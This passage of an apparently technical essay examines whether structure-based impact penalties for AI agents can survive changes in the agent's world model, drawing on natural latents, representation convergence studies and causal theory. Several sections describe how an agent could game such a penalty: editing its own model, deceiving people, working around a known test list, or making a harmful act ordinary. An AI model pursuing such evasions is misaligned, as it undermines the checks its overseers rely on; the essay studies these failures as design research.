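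There may be general limits on automating such choices. *Implications of automated ontology identification* works towards an impossibility result for algorithms for finding the right concepts inside a learned predictor, even when the predictor is guaranteed to compute something close to them. However, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that connecting goals to new models involves many problems of differing difficulty, and that changes in the level of detail form one large category. Discovering a dial belongs to that category and is surely easier to handle than discovering that there are no atoms.

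### Deriving the penalty again

Instead of translating, the designer can write a program that finds the relevant things in any model and rerun it after each update. For the diamond maker, Arbital suggests searching the new model for whatever fits a description of carbon, such as things bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. For a structure-based measure, the simplest program counts the equations an action replaces in the current model. The measure then covers the alarm as soon as the agent discovers it, but it also stops penalising the agent for turning the dial.

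| How the penalty is computed | Turn the dial | Disable the frost alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Old model forecasts and scores | 0 | 0 |
| New model forecasts, old rules scored | 1 | 0 |
| Equations counted again in the new model | 0 | 1 |

Keeping the old rules and adding the new ones would make both acts score 1, but the penalty would then depend on the order in which the agent learned things. Another agent might have noticed the dial on its first day and so never had a rule for the heater that left it out. The two agents could have identical models of the room today, yet only the first would be penalized for turning the dial.

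A more sophisticated program could look for variables that act like mechanisms, but the rule "on if M < D" treats the morning temperature and the dial alike. The program could ask the designers when it can't tell. Arbital favours this for ambiguous goals, but notes that the agent also has to find its programmers in the new model. A comment on the page objects that the whole problem comes from writing the goal directly in the terms of one model. Whatever process taught the agent what a word refers to could teach it again under a new theory. An agent could learn this way that people care about the settings of their heaters. That seems more promising than counting equations, but the penalty would then depend on people's judgements about which changes are serious, whereas the designer had hoped to get those judgements from the structure of the model.

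### Would an agent benefit from hiding its changes?

*Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI that creates and updates its own features, while its designers assign only the reward. If such an agent had a structural penalty, its score would depend on equations it had written itself. Suppose the penalty is β for each replaced equation and the agent expects to turn the dial 100 times. Adding the dial to its model would reduce its total penalty by 100β, minus whatever it lost by making the change.

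Whether the agent has an incentive to revise its model depends on which model it uses to evaluate its plans. If it uses its present model, it counts each future turn of the dial as a mechanism change, even if it will describe the turn differently later, so it gains nothing by revising the model. If it tries to minimise the penalties it will actually receive, it gains the full reduction in penalties that the revision produces. According to Arbital, the things designers would need to prove include that an agent has no motive to influence how its goal is identified, and that it treats the boundaries of the relevant categories as a historical fact.

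In a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), John Wentworth wrote that a person's utility depends on variables in their world model, which need not correspond to anything real, such as the happiness of ghosts. If an agent has to preserve how much happiness a person expects to be able to give the ghosts, it can do so by deceiving that person. Similarly, an agent whose penalty depends on the mechanism changes in its own model could lower the penalty by changing the model without changing its behaviour.

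Designers could remove this motive by training the world model only to predict accurately, without the penalty. But including the dial improves predictions, so an agent that only wanted to understand the room would also add it, and turning it would then carry no penalty. Inspecting the finished model would not reveal whether the agent had added the dial to avoid the penalty or to predict better. The agent could also escape the penalty by leaving out the morning temperature, since turning the dial scores 0 in the model with only H and E, but then it could no longer predict when the heater would come on.

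*Towards a New Impact Measure* quotes the demanding standard that no "clever strategy" should let an advanced agent produce some special type of variance that evades the measure. A plain count of replaced equations fails this standard even when the agent has no strategy. The possibility that an agent would reshape its world model on purpose is inferred from the form of the reward, and no experiment appears to have tested it. *AnyGoal* observed a model partly ignoring the actions it was given, but this came from ordinary training on expert records, with no impact penalty to avoid.

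## Do natural abstractions settle which variables to use?

Revising a world model would do less damage to an impact measure if every good model of an environment had to contain certain quantities, because a designer could define the penalty in terms of them. Wentworth has proposed something close to this, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. He says that abstraction usually means summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. For example, someone across a workshop might need to know how fast a gear is turning, but not how any one of its atoms is moving. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that many different kinds of mind arrive at approximately the same ones.

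### Two conditions for a natural latent

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations without being an observation itself. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider an agent that observes two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and explains the connection between them with a latent variable Λ. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given Λ:

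P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ)

The second, redundancy, requires each part alone to be enough to work out Λ, so that for some functions f₁ and f₂

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in its container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two small regions some distance apart. Either state is enough to estimate the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in the other.

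Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observations X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that can be calculated from either one alone. The earlier urn, which starts with five blue and five red balls, can violate this condition. Suppose one coin decides whether the player replaces a red ball with a blue one or the reverse, and a second decides whether the player then adds or removes a red ball. The urn ends with 6 blue balls and 3 or 5 red ones, or with 4 blue balls and 5 or 7 red ones. The two counts are related, but a red count of 5 is compatible with either blue count, so no informative quantity can be calculated both from the blue count alone and from the red count alone. An agent therefore could not use natural latents to choose between the descriptions of this urn.

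### Translating between two models

In the main theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, have different models but agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, and on the probability of every combination of values. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, exactly when her latent is natural.

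A natural latent is sufficient because Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice can work out her latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must determine it. A natural latent is also necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. This satisfies mediation, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He could equally use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

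The theorem also has an approximate version, with errors measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let H(A | B) be the uncertainty about A that remains after learning B, and let I(X₁; X₂ | B) be the information that X₁ and X₂ still give about each other after learning B. If Λ_A is Alice's latent and Λ_B is Bob's, then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ H(Λ_A | X₁) + H(Λ_A | X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B)

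The first two terms measure how far Alice's latent falls short of redundancy, and the third measures how far Bob's falls short of mediation. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem with this kind of algebra. If Bob also learned X₁, his remaining uncertainty about Λ_A would be at most the first term. The information X₁ gave him about Λ_A would be at most the sum of the other two terms, because it either comes from what X₁ shares with X₂ or concerns what X₂ leaves uncertain about Λ_A.

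If the penalty referred only to natural latents, an agent could therefore recover them after an ontological crisis, as long as its new model made the same predictions about the same two parts of the world. But the function that recovers them might be impractical to compute. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent were a version of Alice's scrambled with such a function, it would contain all the information she wanted and still be useless to her. Wentworth has accepted the criticism that his results ignore how information is represented.

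The theorem's conditions also concern only the probabilities of observations, not the effects of interventions. They can identify a quantity that two models share without showing whether an agent changes a value or a mechanism when it alters that quantity.

### A coin thrown 1,000 times

Suppose that Alice throws a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias θ, the probability of heads. Let X₁ be the first 500 throws and X₂ the last 500. Given θ, the throws are independent, so θ satisfies mediation exactly. If θ is 0.6, the share of heads in either half will be close to 0.6, with a standard error of

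√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022

Either half therefore gives Alice only an estimate of the bias, so she has to round it to satisfy redundancy. If she rounds to the nearest tenth, either half gives 0.6 about 98% of the time.

But rounding weakens mediation, because someone who knows only that the bias is between 0.55 and 0.65 can still use the first half of the throws to guess whether it is near the top or the bottom of that range. If every bias in the range is equally likely, the shares of heads in the two halves correlate at about 0.64. Rounding to the nearest 0.02 reduces this to about 0.06, but then one half gives the correct rounded bias only about 35% of the time. With more throws, Alice could round more finely, but smaller differences within each range would also become detectable. The bias is a natural latent only "to reasonable precision", in the words of *(Approximately) Deterministic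 Natural Latents*.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a simpler quantity. Carol throws a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 throws. Every bias is equally likely at the start. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, mostly because the coin might be nearly fair. By the inequality above, anyone whose model contains the bias therefore has at most that much uncertainty about the first majority. The paper's general bound includes the redundancy error twice and gives 0.12 bits.

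An earlier version of the theory used looser latents, which could remain partly random given the observations, but offered weaker guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that wherever an approximate looser latent exists, a strict one does too. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in that proof and describes the problem as open.

### Lasting mechanisms become variables

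The bias of the coin is also a parameter of a mechanism. Let Aᵢ be 1 if someone throws the coin on occasion i, and let Yᵢ be 1 if it then lands heads. In a model that treats the bias as a constant, the mechanism for Yᵢ is

P(Yᵢ = 1 | Aᵢ = 1) = 0.6

If someone files the coin until it is fair, 0.6 becomes 0.5 in this equation. Doing this before the first of 1,000 throws changes 1,000 mechanisms. But the throws have θ in common, so an agent that built its model from natural latents would make θ a variable with an arrow to every Yᵢ. Filing the coin would then give one root variable a new value and change no mechanisms.

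The same happens with the heated room. Suppose an agent has records of 1,000 days but doesn't know the setting of the dial, which nobody touches. In each half of the records, the heater is on when the morning temperature is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. If morning temperatures vary enough, and those in one half are independent of those in the other, the dial's setting is approximately a natural latent. The heater's wiring is too, because a running heater warms the room in both halves. The agent would therefore add both to its model, giving the five-variable version, in which turning the dial and reversing the heater both have a structural score of 0.

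The morning temperature can also be a natural latent, since thermometers in opposite corners of the room would show the same reading. It is common to different places on one morning, while the dial's setting is common to different mornings. Both meet the same two conditions, so a designer cannot use those conditions to tell values from mechanisms.

Another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples applies to the room with thick stone walls. They consider a process in which one part of the state almost certainly stays the same and information about the rest is lost. They expect the part that stays the same to be approximately a natural latent between the first state and the last. Over 12 hours, the temperature difference between the air and the walls shrinks to 1/4,096 of its initial value, while the walls' temperature hardly changes. The first and last hours therefore have the walls' temperature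 in common, so by this theory it should be a variable. Yet the simplest model of a single evening treated it as a constant, so warming the walls changed a mechanism. This is a problem for a structure-based measure, because the lasting features it was supposed to protect are the ones with the strongest case for being variables.

The result also depends on how much the agent knows. An agent that is certain the bias is 0.6 regards the throws as independent, so it needs no latent variable to explain them and can keep 0.6 as a constant in the equation. Filing the coin would then change a mechanism for this agent, but a value for an agent that is still learning the bias.

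### Counting instances

Natural latents suggest ranking changes by how many instances the altered quantity affects. This morning's temperature affects one evening. The dial's setting affects every day until someone turns it again, and the wiring affects every day for the rest of the heater's life. Filing the coin before the last ten of 1,000 throws affects only those ten, and filing it at the start affects all 1,000.

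A designer could make the penalty proportional to this number. At 1 per day, opening the window for one morning would score 1, turning the dial for a week would score 7, and reversing a heater with ten years left would score about 3,650. Leaving the window open for 90 mornings, which added nothing to the equation count, would score 90. This penalty seems closer to what people meant when they worried about changes to how things work.

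But the scale has no point at which a value becomes a mechanism, and a structure-based measure needs one. Any cut-off, such as 30 days, would be the designer's choice. Without a cut-off, the penalty measures how long an act's effects last and how many things they reach, and the designer could calculate that without classifying anything as a mechanism.

The designer would also have to decide what an instance is, as with the rounds of magazine offers. If the penalty counted only the days on which a new dial setting makes a difference, it would depend on forecasts again.

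### Choosing what to compare

The most serious objection to using natural latents here is that the agent needs variables before it can find a natural latent. Alice and Bob already agree on X₁ and X₂, and dividing the same facts into different variables can give a different natural latent.

Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a central point, each at a distance of 2 or 4 from it, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. If X₁ and X₂ are the particles' positions, the side they are on is a natural latent, because either position reveals it and the positions are independent given the side. If X₁ is instead the sum of the positions and X₂ their difference, the side is no longer a natural latent, because the difference does not reveal it. The natural latent is now whether the particles are in the same place. The difference is 0 when they are, and the sum is 6 or −6 when they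 are not, so either variable reveals this. The sum and difference are also independent given whether the particles are in the same place, so both conditions for a natural latent again hold exactly.

Wentworth replies to this kind of objection that the local, causal structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it. On this view, it would make no sense to start from variables that mix the states of distant patches of space, but agents can describe any single patch however they like, because that does not change the information in it. His critics were only partly persuaded. Describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it is reasonable physics, yet it mixes information from many places. Spirtes pointed out that location also does not help with quantities like inflation.

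Two agents who agree on the observations can still choose different variables. Any two natural latents for the same X₁ and X₂ determine each other, so the theorem identifies the latent only up to relabelling. For the 1,000 days in the heated room, the natural latent is the pair of the dial's setting D and the wiring W. The pair D and D × W contains the same information, so it is just as natural. Turning the dial changes only D in the first pair, but changes both variables in the second. An agent can use the theorem to decide what information to keep, but not how to split it into variables.

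### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, condensation, is more directly about this splitting. *Condensation*, a review of the theory, describes its goals and methods as similar to those of Wentworth's research. Ordinary information theory studies how to store everything in as little space as possible. As *condensation and relevance* explains, condensation also saves space, but it sorts the information into separate pieces rather than mashing it together as compression does. An agent can then answer a typical question by looking up only a few pieces.

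This gives a reason to prefer the pair (D, W) to the pair (D, D × W). With the first pair, an agent that wants to know whether a running heater warms or cools the room can look up W alone. With the second, it would have to look up both variables and divide one by the other. However, the preference depends on which questions the agent typically has to answer, and someone has to decide which those are.

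Condensation probably wouldn't turn the dial back into a mechanism either. If the agent has to predict the heater's state on each of the next 100 days, the dial's setting is relevant to all 100 predictions, so storing it once, as a separate piece, avoids repeating it. As with natural latents, the more instances a feature governs, the stronger the case for making it a variable.

### Do trained networks converge?

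If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, networks trained in different ways should form similar concepts. Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, they arrange these points more similarly, even when some were trained on images and others on text.

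In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested this on 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model, using 1,024 images with matching text. They found that large networks can look similar by chance, because their lists of numbers are longer and they have more layers to search for a match. To correct for this, they shuffled which text went with which image and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

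The correlation between a standard measure of global similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For a measure that checks whether an image's ten nearest neighbours match those of its text, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them.

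*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the convergence is not only local. The researchers connected all 1,024 of each network's points using links with the smallest possible total length, then checked which links each pair of networks shared. After the same correction, all 204 pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and more capable models generally shared more.

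They then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if the two networks disagreed about its length. At one setting, a 1% disagreement removed about 63% of the credit, and only 5.8% of the neighbour score and 5.5% of the link score remained. A stricter test was bound to lower the scores, but the tendency for more capable models to agree more also weakened. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) places the criteria in a single order, with full convergence at the top and the neighbour overlap that researchers cite as evidence for it near the bottom.

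Even full agreement on these measures would not settle which variables to use. Replacing the two particles' positions with their sum and difference multiplies the distance between any two arrangements by √2, so the nearest neighbours, the shortest links and the relative distances all stay the same. A network that stored the positions and one that stored the sum and difference would therefore match perfectly on the neighbour and link scores, even though the two pairs of variables have different natural latents.

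The networks in these experiments also differ from the world models that an impact measure would use. They process images and text, and the language models date from 2023 or earlier. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is no consensus on what such networks are converging to. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in models that predict the results of actions.

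## Can the available actions settle what counts as a mechanism?

Natural latents and comparisons of trained networks both start from observations, which leave the choice of variables open. The available actions might settle that choice. For example, if people can change the positions of two particles one at a time, that may be a reason to use the positions as variables rather than their sum and difference. Economists were tying structure to possible changes in the 1930s, and two recent accounts of causation define mechanisms in terms of what someone can do. If these accounts are right, a designer could work out which actions change a mechanism from a list of the available actions.

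### Relations that survive changes elsewhere

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, imagines testing a car on a flat, dry road. The tests would give an accurate rule relating throttle pressure to top speed, and a driver could rely on it. But the rule could fail as soon as any working part of the car changed. Haavelmo says that such a rule has little autonomy, because it depends on many other relations holding at the same time. The laws of friction have much more autonomy, because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others. Haavelmo took the term "autonomy", and many of the ideas behind it, from a 1938 memorandum by the economist Ragnar Frisch.

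Haavelmo defines autonomy using a class of structures that includes, for any practically conceivable situation, one that would approximately describe the economy. The larger the part of this class in which a relation holds, the more autonomous the relation is. Economists can measure a part of the class by its size, importance or credibility.

For the heated room, let the class contain four equally important structures: the original room, the room with the dial at 16, the room with the reversed heater and the room with the plug pulled. The equation E = M + 5H holds in three of them, all but the room with the reversed heater. The rule "on if M < 20" holds in two. Combining these relations gives E = M + 5 if M < 20 and E = M otherwise, which holds only in the original room. Haavelmo calls such a combined relation confluent and points out that it never has more autonomy than the relations it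 came from.

Haavelmo's definition also separates autonomy from persistence, which depends on the changes that actually occur. In a house where nobody has touched the dial for ten years, "on if M < 20" has held every day. Under the definition, it is still no more autonomous than in a house where the tenants turn the dial daily, provided that the class of structures is the same for both. By contrast, the earlier preference for the simplest model that predicts well led to different conclusions about the dial in these two houses.

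However, someone has to choose that class. Haavelmo calls autonomy "a highly relative concept", because economists might be able to derive any system of relations from a more basic one. He also thinks that economists cannot distinguish the original equations from their combinations by logic alone, and need to know which changes in structure they can reasonably expect.

### Structure relative to a class of interventions

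Hurwicz made this dependence explicit in 1962. According to *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects* (Sims 2011), Haavelmo had justified his equations by the possibility of replacing one while the others continued to hold, and Hurwicz generalised the idea. *Structural VAR's* (Sims 2002) interprets Hurwicz as meaning that a model is structural if it can predict the effects of known types of intervention. The model must specify which of its parts an intervention changes, and the changed model must then be accurate. *Econometric Causality* (Heckman 2023) also credits Hurwicz with the idea that structural parameters stay the same under a class of interventions, but "Not necessarily all interventions". In the heated room, the five degrees that a running heater adds are structural if the class consists of opening windows and turning dials, but not if it also includes rewiring.

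Within a given model, economists make almost exactly the distinction that an impact measure needs. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) distinguishes variables that affect causes from variables that affect causal relationships. For example, bad weather can raise the price of wheat by reducing the harvest. If the weather doesn't enter the demand relation, buyers face a new price but respond to prices as they did before. Heckman adds that whether a variable comes from outside the system in this way depends on the model.

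Hurwicz's definition doesn't by itself settle whether an intervention changes a mechanism, because a model can represent the same intervention in several ways. Suppose a central bank normally sets its interest rate one percentage point above inflation. Inflation is 2%, but for one month the bank sets the rate at 5% instead of 3%. Sims explains that an economist could replace the bank's equation with the constant 5, add a disturbance of 2 to the old equation, or change the equation's coefficients. All three give the same predictions, because the rest of the model stays the same. The convention adopted earlier, which counts changes in the noise of any variable that has direct causes, would at least give them the same score. But the economist could also add a variable for the bank's policy, and then the intervention would only change a value. According to Sims, a 1965 book on a Keynesian model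 with about 150 equations discussed the need for a "parameter" for every possible type of policy intervention. With those parameters, no policy intervention would replace an equation.

### The ball track

Janzing and Garrido Mejia reverse the usual order of definition. Instead of using a causal graph to decide which actions are interventions on a variable, they start with a set of elementary actions, which they treat as basic, and derive the graph from it. The urn of blue and red balls illustrated the version of their definition for single cases. In the statistical version, X causes Y if every elementary action does one of two things:

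- it changes P(X) and preserves P(Y | X), or
- it preserves P(X) and changes P(Y | X).

Their main example is a real experiment in which a child puts a ball on a sloping track and two light barriers measure its speed further along. X is the starting position and Y the speed. An older child tends to start the ball higher, which changes P(X) but not P(Y | X), the way speed depends on position. Moving the light barriers further along, where the ball has lost some speed, changes only P(Y | X). Each distribution can be changed without the other, so position causes speed.

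To see why speed does not also cause position, suppose there are only two positions, high and low, and two speeds, fast and slow. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | P(high) | P(fast given high) | P(fast given low) | P(fast) | P(high given fast) | P(high given slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Older child | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
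| Barriers moved | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Both changed to match | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The first three columns describe the model in which position causes speed, and the last three the reverse model. Replacing the child changes only P(high) in the first model but all three values in the second. Moving the barriers also changes all three values in the second. To change P(fast) alone, as in the last row, someone would have to find a child who starts the ball high 61% of the time and also alter the apparatus by exactly the right amount. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider such matched changes contrived and therefore do not treat them as elementary.

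They prove that the reverse direction fails when X and Y have the same finite number of values, every combination of values has a positive probability, and the table of these probabilities has full rank, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Under these conditions, any change to P(X) that preserves P(Y | X) changes both P(Y) and P(X | Y), so the action fits neither description when X and Y are swapped.

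Suppose the track also has a middle position, from which the ball is fast half the time. A child who has been using all three positions equally begins to use the middle less and each end more, by the same amount. Balls are still fast half the time, so P(Y) stays the same, but P(X | Y) changes. In the reverse model, this counts as a change to the mechanism for position, so a designer would need a different action, such as moving the barriers, to rule that model out.

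### One action's verdict depends on the others

Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept that, even where the conditions hold, whether an action is an intervention on a particular variable depends on what the other elementary actions do. They call this possibly worrisome but see no way to avoid it when inspecting the physical system doesn't settle the question.

In a larger version of Janzing and Garrido Mejia's urn, the types of ball are numbered from 1 to 10, and the player can exchange any ball for one of the next type up or down, or add and remove balls of type 1. By their definition, the number of balls of each type then depends on the numbers of all higher types, which gives 45 arrows. If the player can add and remove balls of type 10 instead of type 1, all 45 arrows reverse. Exchanging a ball of type 9 for one of type 10 is a value change in the first game, because it sets a root variable,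 but a mechanism change in the second, although the player does the same thing. Janzing and Garrido Mejia concede that this dependence on the available actions starkly contradicts the spirit of modularity, but think that abstract causal relations may well depend on context in this way.

Reversing a causal arrow doesn't always change whether an action counts as changing a mechanism. In another of their examples, X is the total amount of food that the rabbits in a hutch eat and Y is the amount per rabbit. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits raises the total and leaves the amount per rabbit alone, so Y causes X. When food is short, adding rabbits reduces the amount per rabbit and leaves the total alone, so X causes Y. Adding rabbits changes a mechanism in both cases, though not the same one.

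Their framework does have a stability that the equation count lacked. If an action changes one mechanism in a large model, they prove that it changes at most one after a modeller drops some of the variables, as long as no dropped variable is a common cause of two that remain. They count a root variable's own distribution as a mechanism, so opening the window, turning the dial and reversing the heater each change one mechanism in the five-variable model of the room, and still change one after the modeller drops the dial and the wiring. The theorem does not cover dropping the morning temperature M, which affects both the heater and the evening. With M dropped, an act that warmed the morning to 22 degrees would change two mechanisms, because the heater would be off and the evening's equation would become E = 22 + 5H.

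The same definition makes this count useless as a penalty. Every elementary action changes at most one mechanism, so a plan's score can't exceed its number of elementary actions, and opening a window gets the same score as reversing the heater. Excluding root variables gives the two acts different scores again, but then the score for turning the dial again depends on whether the model includes the dial.

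### Mechanisms as predictions that survive actions

Cohen also starts from actions, but asks which predictions remain reliable after an agent has acted. Suppose a line of dominoes is always pushed at the start. An agent could use either domino 5 or domino 6 to predict whether domino 7 falls. If someone removes domino 6, domino 5 still falls but domino 7 stays up, so the prediction from domino 5 fails. The prediction from domino 6 still holds, since neither domino 6 nor domino 7 falls. It also holds if any earlier domino is removed, but not if a barrier is placed between dominoes 6 and 7.

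For Cohen, a mechanism is a prediction of this kind, and knowing a mechanism includes knowing which actions leave it valid. An action is a "surgical" intervention, relative to a set of mechanisms, if it invalidates exactly one of them and replaces it with a new one. His account therefore resembles Haavelmo's, but uses the agent's actions instead of the economist's conceivable structures.

So two agents can disagree about the same dominoes. An agent that can reach only the first four cannot act in a way that distinguishes the two predictions, so it has no reason to prefer domino 6 as the cause of domino 7's fall, while an agent that can reach further does. Cohen says explicitly that the change of mechanism "happens in the agent's model" and not in the underlying system, because the underlying states are not already divided into variables. This seems right, but it means his theory describes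 the dependence on the world model without removing it.

### Choosing variables so that changes are small

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, as Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe it, is the assumption that changing the set-up of an experiment often changes the mechanisms of only a few variables. Earlier, a score based on this assumption helped find the arrows between given variables. A designer might also use it to choose the variables themselves, by preferring a description in which real changes affect few mechanisms. If people usually move two particles one at a time, this favours describing the particles by their individual positions rather than by combinations of those positions.

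The sparseness criterion is an awkward basis for a penalty because it tends to remove the penalty from the acts that would otherwise have the highest scores. Suppose a model of a house contains a heater, a fan and a water pump but not the electricity supply. Cutting the power replaces three equations. A modeller who wants changes to be sparse will add the supply as a variable. Cutting the power then gives one root variable a new value and replaces no equation. The more mechanisms an act disrupts together, the stronger the reason to add a variable that represents the act as a single change.

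### Recovering variables from interventions

Researchers in causal representation learning try to learn causal variables from raw data such as camera images. As Cohen describes the field, much of the work relies on assumptions about how the data arise, and some also uses data from interventions. The aim is often to prove a theorem about when the data determine the variables up to reordering and rescaling, and a simple theorem of this type has a short proof.

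Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be hidden variables in a structural causal model with linear equations and independent noise terms that all vary. The agent sees only n measurements, x = GZ, where G is an unknown invertible matrix. It also has n large batches of data, and in each batch a hard intervention holds a different hidden variable constant. The agent can then recover every hidden variable up to order and scale.

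The proof uses the fact that each hidden variable is a weighted sum of the measurements, Zᵢ = hᵢ · x, where hᵢ is a list of weights. In the batch where Zᵢ stays at the value c, every data point satisfies

hᵢ · x = c

Only this linear equation and its multiples hold throughout that batch, because the noise keeps the other hidden variables varying. The agent can therefore recover the weights from the data, except for their overall scale. It doesn't know which batch belongs to which variable, so the order is arbitrary.

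Neither ambiguity affects the equation count, because renaming a variable or changing its units does not change how many equations an act replaces. Where the theorem applies, it gives a designer a way to determine how information is divided into variables. Natural latents did not, because two of them could contain the same information but divide it differently.

However, the theorem assumes that each intervention held exactly one of the right variables fixed. In the earlier example of two particles on a line, the measurements are C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂. If someone holds the first particle at 0, every data point satisfies 2C − D = 0, which reveals that particle's position because 2C − D is three times P₁. Holding the second particle at 0 reveals its position in the same way. But if a machine moves both particles together so that C stays at 7 in one batch and D stays at 8 in another,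 the agent will conclude, by the same proof, that C and D are the hidden variables.

Data can reveal some failures of the assumption. If a batch held two of three hidden variables constant, its data would satisfy two separate equations. The agent would notice this, but it could not tell from that batch which combinations of the two equations corresponded to the original variables. But when a batch satisfies only one equation, the agent cannot tell from the data whether the constant quantity was a natural variable or a contrived mixture. That depends on which actions count as acting on one thing, and a theorem of this type assumes an answer to that question.

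### Whose actions count?

The designer of an impact measure could use either the agent's actions or people's actions to decide what counts as a mechanism. The ball track shows how the two can differ. If a machine could swap the child and adjust the apparatus with one command, the matched change in the last row of the table would be a single step. The command would change P(fast) and preserve P(X | Y), as a value change would in the model where speed causes position, but people watching would see a new relation between position and speed. If the machine could also make the two ordinary changes separately, neither causal direction would fit all three actions, and the definition would give no arrow.

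Janzing and Garrido Mejia do not define an elementary action within their framework. They hope that science can help, and point to quantum computing, where researchers treat an operation as elementary if they can describe a physical interaction that implements it. By that standard, turning a dial and rewiring a heater are both enormously complex, so the standard is unlikely to distinguish them in the way a designer wants.

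Using the agent's own actions also weakens the measure as the agent becomes more capable. An agent that learns to rewire heaters has good reason to add the wiring to its world model, and with hard interventions the consistency test of Rubenstein and colleagues requires this addition. The score for reversing a heater then falls to 0 as soon as the agent can do it.

People's actions are a better reference. Suppose the residents of a house ordinarily open windows and turn the dial. The rule "on if M < 20" fails when they turn the dial, but "on if M < D" and E = M + 5H hold whatever they do. If a designer counted a broken relation only when ordinary actions leave it intact, opening the window and turning the dial would score 0 and reversing the heater would score 1. The model with M, D, H and E gives the same scores, and most people would probably choose them too. The scores would also stay the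 same when the agent learned new skills, provided that somebody could translate the residents' actions into the agent's new model.

People can still dispute whose actions count. An electrician can reverse the heater, and if electricians count, the wiring becomes something that people ordinarily change. A list of everything that anyone can do would include arson, but if the list includes only what most people do, the measure will penalise an agent for a useful repair that nobody has tried before. Someone has to decide which actions are ordinary, and Haavelmo faced the same kind of decision when he asked which changes in structure were reasonable to expect.

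An agent could also change the list. If it gave every household a remote control that reversed the heater, reversing heaters would soon be an ordinary action, and the agent could then do it without a penalty.

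## Can a measure of structural impact avoid the choice of representation?

A designer who uses people's ordinary actions to decide what counts as a mechanism still has to list the relations that an act might break. Alternatively, the designer could stop asking which equations an act replaces and measure something that all accurate models agree on, such as how warm the room gets after a cold morning or what people can still achieve in it.

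### A fixed list of tests

The small version of the interventional distance, which compared evening temperatures after three chosen morning temperatures, was already a measure of this kind. Suppose the designer extends the list from three morning temperatures to 15, setting M to each whole number from 10 to 24. An act's score is still the average size of the change it makes to the evening temperature E. This score is an illustration, not a published measure.

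Opening the window still scores 0. Turning the dial from 20 to 16 makes the evening 5 degrees colder in the four tests from 16 to 19, so it scores 20/15, or 1.33. Reversing the heater makes the evening 10 degrees colder in the ten tests below 20, so it scores 100/15, or 6.67.

Every model that contains M and E and predicts these tests correctly gives the same three scores. It doesn't matter whether the dial's setting is a constant in the heater's equation or a variable of its own, because the tests leave the dial wherever the act left it. If an agent adds the dial to its world model, the equation count for turning the dial falls to 0, but the test score stays at 1.33.

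However, the scores depend on what the tests set and record. Suppose we also set D, the dial's setting, to 16 in half of the tests and 20 in the other half, and try every morning temperature at both settings. The agent's turn of the dial then changes no result.

| Variables the tests set | Outcome recorded | Open the window | Turn the dial | Reverse the heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | E | 0 | 1.33 | 6.67 |
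| M and D | E | 0 | 0 | 5.33 |
| M, D and the wiring W | E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | H | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |

The designer chooses which variables the tests set. Those variables count as inputs, and everything the tests don't set is treated as part of the mechanism, so the designer is still choosing between values and mechanisms. The score also depends on which outcome the designer records. If the designer records the heater's state H instead of the evening temperature, turning the dial scores higher than reversing the heater.

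The test score still improves on the equation count, because the designer makes the choice once, anyone can read the list, and the agent can't change its score by adding variables. But the list has to specify how to carry out each test. In a room with thick stone walls, chilling only the air to 14 degrees in the morning would lead to a different evening temperature than chilling the walls as well. An agent that knew the list could also work around it, for example by rewiring the heater to cool the room only on mornings below 10 degrees, and score 0.

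### Attainable utility

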